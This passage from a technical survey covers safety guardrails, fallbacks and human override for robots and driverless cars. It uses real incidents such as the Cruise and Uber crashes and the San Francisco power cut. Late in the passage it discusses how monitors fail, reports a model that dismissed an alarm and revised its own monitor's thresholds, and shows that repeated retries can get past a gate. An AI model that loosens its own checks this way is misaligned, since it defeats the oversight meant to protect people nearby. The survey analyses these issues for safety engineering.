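| Category | What happens | Arm bolted to the floor | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a stop, then power goes off | Stops under control, then brakes | Falls, unless it has first reached a posture that needs no power |
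| 2 | The motors stop the machine and keep their power | Holds its position | Can stay standing while its balance controller works |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine with powered motors could start moving again. A humanoid that halts on its feet avoids a fall but needs a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered and so doesn't qualify. It could instead sit or kneel before the power goes off, which would fit category 1. But the robot would still be moving while it lowers itself, perhaps beside the person who pressed the button. Lowering itself also requires a working balance controller, which may be the part that failed.

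The problem mainly affects legged robots. *Humanoid Factors* also lists variants with a human-like upper body on a fixed or wheeled base. A robot stays upright without power if its base is wide enough.

Standards for balancing robots are still being written. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was developed around arms that can stand still without power. By 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A new standard alone will not fill the gap that Ding and colleagues identified. Until engineers can quantify how reliably a humanoid stays on its feet after a stop command, keeping people out of the area where it could fall is probably the more dependable protection.

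### Driving systems with a separate checker

Carmakers have versions of the same design on the road. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, which the company presented in January 2026 as the software behind driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two driving programs in parallel. One is a neural network that goes from sensor data to a driving path. The other is a conventional modular program that serves as a safety check. NVIDIA described an evaluator that lets the learned program drive when confidence in it is high and otherwise relies on the conventional one. This resembles Simplex, but the evaluator tests confidence rather than recoverability. Even when confidence is high, the learned program may take the car into a state from which the conventional one cannot recover.

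Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model in 2017. The model defines a minimum distance to the car in front and a required response when the gap becomes shorter. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during a half-second reaction time and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. The minimum gap is then 25.7 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder, whatever its planner proposes. The rule is easy to check, but it relies on measured distances and on assumptions about how hard other cars can brake.

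### The Cruise collision

A driverless car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term overstates the requirement, since the risk need not be the lowest possible.

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach such a condition. Koopman reconstructed the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

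| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
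| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body caused wheel slip, without which the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Two fallbacks failed. The first, emergency braking, came too late. When she entered its lane, the car sped up slightly for half a second, and it would have avoided her if it had started braking then instead. The second, pulling over, started promptly and worked as designed, but it was designed for another kind of crash.

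Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* explains that a collision-detection subsystem chose how the car responded after a crash. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise told the regulator that the software wrongly classified this crash as a lateral collision, so the car pulled over. The car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, and Koopman reports that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

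The car had evidence against that decision. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least their approval, because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian and then lost track of them.

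This seems right, because the two possible mistakes differ so much in severity. A car that stays put after a minor bump blocks a lane for a few minutes, while one that moves with a person underneath can kill them. A fallback that involves movement should therefore require positive evidence that the way is clear, including the space under the car, and losing track of someone doesn't count as such evidence.

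According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 for all 950 units of its driverless software that contained the subsystem. The investigators had found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense, but nobody had designed the components for a pedestrian lying low in front of the car. A formal proof about the pull-over manoeuvre would not have helped unless its model of the world included a person under the vehicle.

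### Backups that fail with everything else

Engineers usually test a fallback on one machine at a time. Vehicles in a fleet share software, maps and a communications network, so one fault can trigger the same fallback in hundreds of cars. Other drivers can go around one stopped car, but ten at the same junction can trap an ambulance. Testing a single car would not have revealed the queue of confirmation requests that built up during the San Francisco power cut. An operator should work out how many vehicles would stop if each shared service failed, and whether traffic could still get through. Some vehicles may need a fallback that keeps them moving slowly to a better place, as long as they can still perceive their surroundings well enough.

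That condition is often the hardest to meet. Desai and colleagues' proof assumes that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds. If the system switches to the backup because the estimate is bad, the backup relies on the same bad estimate.

Engineers can reduce this risk by ranking fallbacks by the equipment and information they need. Braking in a straight line needs little more than brakes and steering. Pulling over also needs a map, the car's position and a view of the next lane. If the cameras fail, the car may have to stop where it is, even though the roadside would be safer.

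A stored plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, can partly help when sensors fail because it needs no new sensor data. However, the decision module checked the plan against the scene before the failure. That check may be good enough for the two or three seconds a car needs to stop, but during a 20-second search for a parking place, a cyclist could ride into the planned path.

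## Human override: approval, assistance, takeover and emergency stop

A fallback can stop a robot, but a person often has to work out what should happen next. People can also step in earlier, before the robot acts or while it is moving. The four forms of human override differ in who starts the intervention and how quickly the person must act.

| Form | Who starts it | What the person needs | Link | Time available | What the machine does meanwhile |
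|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine, before an action its rules class as risky | The exact action, its target and what could go wrong | A screen or voice | Seconds to hours | Holds without starting the action |
| Remote advice | The machine, when it is unsure | Live camera views, the question and the machine's own plan | A mobile network that can carry video | Seconds to a few minutes | Keeps going if it safely can, otherwise waits |
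| Takeover | The machine or the person | Speed, surroundings and what the machine was about to do | Controls within reach, or a very fast remote link | Roughly 3 to 10 seconds | Stays in control until the person takes over or time runs out |
| Emergency stop | The person | A sign that something is wrong | A wired button or a monitored radio link | About a second | Continues the dangerous motion |

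### Approval before a risky action

Approval gives a person the most time to decide because the machine has not started yet. The rule that stops a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop could instead make the robot ask its owner to confirm. The request has to include enough detail for the owner to judge the action. The owner would answer "Pour a full mug of water onto the laptop?" differently from "Continue with step 5?"

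An approval can go out of date. If the owner approves pouring hot water into a teapot and a child then reaches across the table, the robot still needs to stop. The constraint checks therefore have to run again just before the action. Motional, a robotaxi company, lets remote staff approve a plan the car proposes, but the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

Approval is also evidence only of what the person can judge. For example, Or lists operator confirmation as evidence that an action fits the person's intent, but confirmation doesn't show that the aisle is clear, especially if the operator is looking at the same outdated map the robot is using.

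The main danger of requiring human approval is that operators start to approve requests without checking them. Suppose a robot requests approval 200 times in a shift, and one request is dangerous. At ten seconds each, the operator spends 33 minutes on approvals, nearly all for safe actions. After 150 harmless requests, most people will approve the next one at a glance. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo and that software cannot check by itself.

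### How a robot decides to ask for help

A robot should ask for help when it might otherwise guess wrong, but asking at every slight doubt makes it a nuisance. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to choose between asking and acting.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes several possible next actions, labels each with a letter, and adds an option for "none of these". It then gives each letter a probability. Language models are often overconfident, so engineers first calibrate these probabilities on scenes where they know the right action. For each scene, they record a score:

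score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right action

The score is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. With 99 calibration scenes and a target of 85 per cent, the threshold is the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both options remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, only that option would remain and the robot would go ahead.

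In new scenes like the calibration scenes, the remaining options include the right action at least 85 per cent of the time. When several options remain, the person chooses between them, so the robot gets the right action at least that often if the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on simulated and real robots with the language models of the time. It met its target success rates while needing 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with.

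An 85 per cent success rate may be acceptable for sorting toys, but it's far too low for anything dangerous. To guarantee 99 per cent success with 99 calibration scenes, engineers must set the threshold at the highest calibration score. A single scene that the model badly misjudged can then make the robot ask about almost everything. The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally, so putting the wrong bowl in a cupboard counts the same as putting the metal one in the microwave.

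CoFineLLM, a 2025 successor, fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets of options at the same confidence level, so that the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions. INSIGHT, also from 2025, extends asking for help to VLA models, which output motions instead of choosing from a written list. It trains a small network that uses the policy's uncertainty about each successive piece of its output to predict when the policy needs help. Changes in uncertainty over time predicted the need for help much better than one overall score did.

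### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles on public roads already send requests for help to people. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Their replies, including letters from Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), are the most detailed public account so far. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures the companies supplied later.

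| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | What the vehicle does if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not stated in its letter |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Comes to a "safe state" |
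| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Not stated in its letter |
| Waymo | No, except for a 2 mph nudge off a fast road | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Looks for a place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. In normal operation, its staff answer questions or suggest a path, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time staff need to look at the scene. The car remains in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

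All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its vehicles can get. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent and, even if the agents were never idle, less than 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride on average. The cars therefore do most of their driving without help, although a few difficult trips could still involve long stretches of assistance.

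Delay on the link matters less when a remote agent advises the car than when someone drives it remotely. Senator Markey's office criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, whose median delay is 100 milliseconds longer than that of agents in the US. If an agent takes several seconds to study a scene, another tenth of a second makes little difference. It matters more that the agent's answer is right and that the car can detect a wrong one.

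A driverless car can act on a wrong answer from remote assistance, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

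The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when an agent suggests a path and the car can see a cyclist on it, but much less so when the car asks a question because it can't work out the answer itself. In Austin the car had already made the right decision, and a human's answer caused it to change that decision. As in the Cruise collision, moving was the riskier choice. Waymo could have a second agent confirm that a possible school bus has no active signals before the car drives on, which would take only a few seconds.

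Remote staff also help after collisions. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, had pulled over without waiting for anyone. Waymo wrote in its letter, however, that its cars are also designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from a person. Koopman's objection to the Cruise design would apply to Waymo's too, unless the car has good evidence that nobody is underneath it.

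### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 tested what happens when many cars request help at once. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but had added the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. These requests had worked in smaller outages.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a January hearing declined to disclose how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks after the hearing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the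 number caused by waiting for an agent.

The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the volume of confirmation requests "began to markedly exceed" the usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. It has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited.

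Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so they can answer 210 a minute. If 250 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait almost two minutes. A system that normally answers in seconds can therefore fail when demand rises slightly above its capacity.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), is more critical. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city had records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars by hand, while Waymo knew of only two such cars.

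Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Some cars blocked one another. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that agents may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each request separately. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, but a larger disaster could increase the need for help while cutting the network connection used to provide it.

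Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. These changes should help in another power cut. An earthquake would raise different questions, such as whether a bridge is safe to cross, and perhaps no agent would know the answer. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

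### Taking over a moving vehicle

A person who takes over has to notice the request, look at the road, understand the situation and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer.

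Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety design, because the slow drivers are the ones at risk. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from automation at 70 miles an hour when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 59 to 804 metres. People respond faster in an emergency, but the range shows how much they differ without time pressure.

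Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being fully in control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. They had lost situation awareness, the up-to-date knowledge of where other cars are and what they are likely to do. A takeover request can help by showing why it was issued, such as a closed lane ahead, but a driver still needs time to check the mirrors.

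Remote takeover adds communication delay to the operator's reaction time. Motional reported that video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and a command takes 0.08 seconds to return. If the operator needs one second to react, a car at 10 miles an hour travels 6 metres before it responds, and a car at 70 travels 43 metres. Motional doesn't allow remote driving. Tesla's letter says an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10, which limits the distance it travels during the delay.

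### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes failures by both the driver and the system.

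| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software repeatedly changes its classification |
| 1.2 s | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 s | It sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 s | The driver takes the steering wheel |

The driver looked away from the road about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

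But the design depended heavily on that attention. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour when the delay began and hit her at 39. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut its speed at impact to below 20 miles an hour.

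Uber kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off while Uber's system was driving, so the driver was the main protection against a sudden hazard. The software gave her no warning during the 5.4 seconds between detecting Herzberg and sounding the alarm. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber changed the system after the crash and told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

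The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Complacency is predictable, so the driver alone should not be blamed. People find it hard to watch for rare errors for hours, and every uneventful trip gives them another reason to relax. A system that relies on a watching driver should check where the driver is looking and respond within seconds if they look away, while the vehicle still has room to stop.

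### Emergency stop

An emergency stop is the simplest form of override because the person pressing it doesn't need to understand the cause of the problem or choose a better action. But they have to see the danger and reach the button. If the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and someone takes one second to react, it travels 1.2 metres before braking and another 0.45 metres while stopping. If the button is three steps away, the robot may hit something before the person gets there.

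Industrial robots often come with a handheld control that has a three-position switch. An operator working close to a moving arm holds the switch halfway down. The arm stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

A wireless stop button needs protection against a lost signal, so it usually transmits a regular "all is well" message. If the robot receives none for a set time, such as 0.2 seconds, it stops. A weak radio link then causes unnecessary stops, but a dead battery can't silently disable the button.

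Bystanders usually have less control than operators. According to the SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

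### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car keeps driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop, though it may begin sooner after a severe failure. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130. At that speed, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

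Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but it would not have been enough for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. The regulation sensibly requires the car to stop by itself if nobody responds. It also requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. Safety therefore doesn't depend on every driver responding quickly, as long as the system detects its limits more than half a kilometre before reaching them.

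From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as mobile robots in factories and on farms, to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, so a designer cannot treat the supervisor as a remote driver. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and alert them to dangerous situations, and it must not run when the supervisory function is inactive. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, so a company could still overload one person with alerts.

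The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law. It also sets no response times, so a stop button could meet the requirement even if the operator would rarely reach it in time.

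The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require emergency plans from driverless-vehicle companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and joint exercises to test the plans. Waymo told the same regulators that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue they needed to address in their current rulemaking. The city has the better case, because fixing the cause of one backlog doesn't show whether a company's staff could cope with a different one.

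## Combining the functions, recording decisions and measuring the result

A robot's guardrails can produce different results for the same action. Suppose the warehouse robot is about to enter an aisle. The distance filter would allow 0.7 metres per second, the camera monitor has raised an alarm about glare, the model that checks plans hasn't finished, and a remote operator has just pressed "continue". The motors need a single command, so engineers have to decide in advance how to combine these results.

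### From several verdicts to one decision

In Or's formulation, the guardrail allows an action only if every required check passes. The formula does not specify which of the four decisions other than "allow" should follow a failed check.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) gives a rule for this choice for robots that work beside people. The program first derives a risk level from the distance between person and robot. Excessive speed or contact force can raise the level, and an emergency signal raises it to the maximum. Additional violations cannot lower it. The program then picks the mildest action allowed at that level.

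| Risk level | Continue | Slow down | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

Rashid wrote the program in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that it follows this table and never intervenes more harshly than the table requires. The proofs don't cover the distance thresholds or the sensor readings. The table also relies on the assumption that a harsher intervention is always at least as safe as a milder one. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but an emergency stop can make a balancing humanoid fall on someone, so a humanoid would need a different ranking of interventions.

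People's commands need a place in the order too. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes four levels of priority for robots that share a space: human and emergency-stop commands, then certified collision avoidance, then actions that the mission depends on, and finally efficiency and comfort. Putting people first makes sense when they say "stop" but is riskier when they say "continue", as the remote agent in Austin did when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus. Pressing "continue" does not remove the glare from the camera, so the system should still take the camera alarm into account.

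The order of the checks also matters. Fast checks can run first, so that the system doesn't run a slow model on an action that a simple rule forbids. But a check that changes an action can invalidate the result of an earlier check. If the plan checker sends the robot around a wet floor, the new route may pass too close to a shelf. The filter for physical limits therefore has to run last, on the command that will reach the motors.

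A monitor can reject a command to one part of a robot without stopping the rest. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) tested a mobile robot whose arm had to stay folded while it drove. When a program asked the arm to unfold during a five-metre drive, the monitor rejected the request and the robot kept driving. The monitor would accept a new request once the robot had arrived. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly suggests matching the response to the severity of the violation, by restricting single actions when the violation is local and transferring control to the safe controller when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

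The strictest response to a violation is a halt that the planner cannot undo. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), any violation stops the task, and the monitor rejects every later action. This keeps the planner from trying alternatives until one passes the check, but the robot then needs a fallback that doesn't go through the halted planner.

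### When a slow check has not finished

Whenever the slow check is running, a guardrail that treats a missing verdict as approval lets the robot act without that check's protection, and one that treats it as a refusal stops the robot.

A better rule is that, while the robot waits for an answer, it may take only actions that leave it able to obey either a yes or a no. Suppose the plan checker needs 2 seconds to decide whether the robot may enter an aisle that starts 2 metres ahead. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot would be 0.4 metres inside the aisle when the answer arrived. At 0.7 metres per second, it would travel 1.4 metres while waiting and need another 0.53 metres to stop, including its usual margin, so it could keep moving and still stop before the aisle if the answer was no.

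Kim, Chen and colleagues recommend this division of labour, in which the filter on motor commands makes cautious adjustments while the check on the plan finishes. One tested example is AESOP, which limits a drone's descent while a language model chooses a landing place. Dong and colleagues report that the drone reached the recovery region in every test scenario with AESOP, far more often than with a planner that ignored the language model's delay. They conclude that only checks that are fixed in advance and need little computation have to run at the speed of the control loop.

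Two models of different speeds can also share the monitoring. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) presents a household monitor in which a fast model labels camera images green, yellow or red. A red label overrides the robot at once, while a yellow label sends the scene to a slower model for deeper analysis. To save computing power, the fast model processes one image per second while the label is green and five per second otherwise. A child can reach a hot stove in less than a second, so the robot would still need faster checks on distance and force.

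In the scheme from *Embodied AI in 6G Networks*, robots that have not agreed by a deadline stop waiting, and each carries out a preset response, such as braking, hovering or slowing down. Designers need a similar default in case the guardrail crashes. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions in that case, which they acknowledge can cause failures when time is short. For a car in the middle of a junction, finishing the last plan that passed its checks, as Black-Box Simplex does, is probably safer than stopping immediately.

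### How strict checks cause needless stops

When an action must pass every check, false alarms accumulate. If seven checks each wrongly reject 2 per cent of acceptable actions and their errors are independent, together they reject about 13 per cent.

Safety margins can also add up. Kim, Chen and colleagues' household robot carries a hot pan past a child. It needs 0.3 metres of clearance to avoid a collision and 1 metre to protect the child from the heat. Suppose the best route leaves 1.2 metres between the pan and the child, and the robot's estimate of the child's position may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The plan checker requires 1 metre, the motion filter adds 0.3 metres, and the monitor adds 0.1 metres for the position error. The total is 1.4 metres, so no route passes, and the robot stops with the hot pan in its gripper.

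The guardrail should use the larger of the first two distances, not their sum, because a pan that is 1 metre from the child is already more than 0.3 metres away. The position error is separate and must be added, which brings the required distance to 1.1 metres, so the robot can take the route.

Kim, Chen and colleagues would have the gate on motor commands check whether the robot can keep that clearance. This seems right, since that gate has the current distances, while the gate on plans may be several seconds behind. But both gates now depend on the same estimate of where the child is, so one error in that estimate can cause both to fail.

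### Independent monitors and shared causes

Engineers often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10 per cent of hazards and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 per cent. But if half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as glare on a camera they both use, that cause hides 5 per cent of all hazards from both. Their unrelated misses coincide for another 0.3 per cent of hazards, so the pair misses just over 5 per cent. A third monitor that uses the same camera cannot bring this below 5 per cent.

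Engineers can look for shared causes by testing both monitors on the same hazards. If two monitors with these miss rates fail independently, they should miss about 10 of the same hazards out of 1,000. If they miss 50 of the same hazards, the second monitor adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

Shared training data can cause a policy and its guardrail to fail together, just as a shared camera, clock or map can. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore want the two to share as little training data as possible, including examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Because this is hard to ensure for large models, they also call for ways to measure the risk of shared failures.

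Some of the most efficient failure monitors, including the progress probe, SAFE and part of VLA-FAIL, don't meet this demand for separation because they read the policy's internal activations. Kim, Chen and colleagues prefer monitors that read explicit outputs, such as plans, trajectories and commands, unless the policy's designers deliberately expose its internal representations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also favours explicit states, partly because engineers can then trace each alarm to the requirement behind it.

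Reading activations is still worthwhile because they may reveal early that the policy has strayed from its task, and reading them adds almost no delay. But the monitor can inherit the policy's mistakes. If the policy misidentifies a fork as a spoon, its activations may look just like those of a successful run. Retraining the policy also changes its activations, so engineers have to refit the monitor. A sensible compromise is to let such a monitor add restrictions but never lift one, so that the checks on force and distance still apply in full if it misses a problem.

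*RoboMATCH* (2026) makes the monitor even less independent, because the model that controls the robot also chooses the monitor's thresholds. In one recorded run, the model classified an alarm as false, caused by drift in the object tracking, then revised the monitor and continued. This helps the robot finish its task, but a model that has misinterpreted the scene could dismiss a real alarm in the same way, so such a monitor is better regarded as part of the policy than as a guardrail.

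### Replacing the policy without redoing the safety argument

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* works out when the safety argument for a guardrail still holds after developers retrain the policy. It first shows why a common method fails. Engineers often calibrate a gate to wrongly accept a dangerous action at most, say, 5 per cent of the time, but many planners propose another action whenever the gate rejects one. If ten dangerous proposals arrive in a row and the gate's errors on them are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. With fifty proposals it is 92 per cent. Ordinary retrying is enough to cause this, so a new policy that retries more often than the old one makes the robot less safe even though the gate hasn't changed.

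The gate can avoid this problem by working out the set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal, and limiting the chance that this set contains any dangerous action. For the warehouse robot with 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, the set could be every speed up to 1 metre per second. The policy can then propose fifty speeds or five hundred without raising the risk. The paper proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the limit on accepting dangerous actions to hold for every possible policy.

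For a whole run, the result is

chance of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside the gate's uncertainty set at any point during the run. Each ε is the chance that, at one step, the gate permits an action that is unsafe for at least one state in that set. η is the risk that remains in the fallback's design. If the gate uses a deterministic calculation, such as the stopping-distance formula, and that calculation is correct, every ε is zero.

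The bound holds even if someone replaces the policy during a run, as long as the policy can reach the motors only through the gate and none of its outputs can loosen the gate. A rule that skips the check whenever the policy's confidence score is high would violate the second condition.

Γ has to cover the entire run. If the uncertainty set has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step and the gate makes ten decisions a second, the bound grows to 3.6 per cent after an hour. The set must also be valid whatever the policy does, and conformal calibration on runs of one policy doesn't by itself ensure this. Engineers who retrain the policy may therefore be able to keep a distance filter as it is, but they should recalibrate their failure detectors.

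A new policy can still make the robot less useful, because the gate may reject more of its proposals. The proof also covers only a single gate, so a robot with separate gates for its wheels and its arm would need further analysis.

A second theorem concerns what the sensors cannot tell apart. Suppose a stack of boxes hides part of an aisle, and a person may or may not be standing behind it. Driving on is safe only if nobody is there. Let a be the chance that the gate permits driving on when someone is there, and b the chance that it refuses when nobody is. Let d measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

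a + b + d ≥ 1

If the data look the same either way, d is 0, and any gate that permits at most 1 per cent of the dangerous drives has to refuse at least 99 per cent of the safe ones. If a camera at the far end of the aisle raises d to 0.6, that minimum falls to 39 per cent. The designers can fence off the aisle so that nobody can be there, or the robot can do something that is safe in both cases, such as creeping forward for a better view. Otherwise the robot has to use its fallback.

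### A simulated test of the whole chain

Few experiments have tested all four functions together. Qin and colleagues did so in 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base. Each trial used one of six skills in one of four settings, ranging from a relaxed simulation to a space shared with people. In half the trials, the agent requested an action it had no authority to take, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, something went wrong during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

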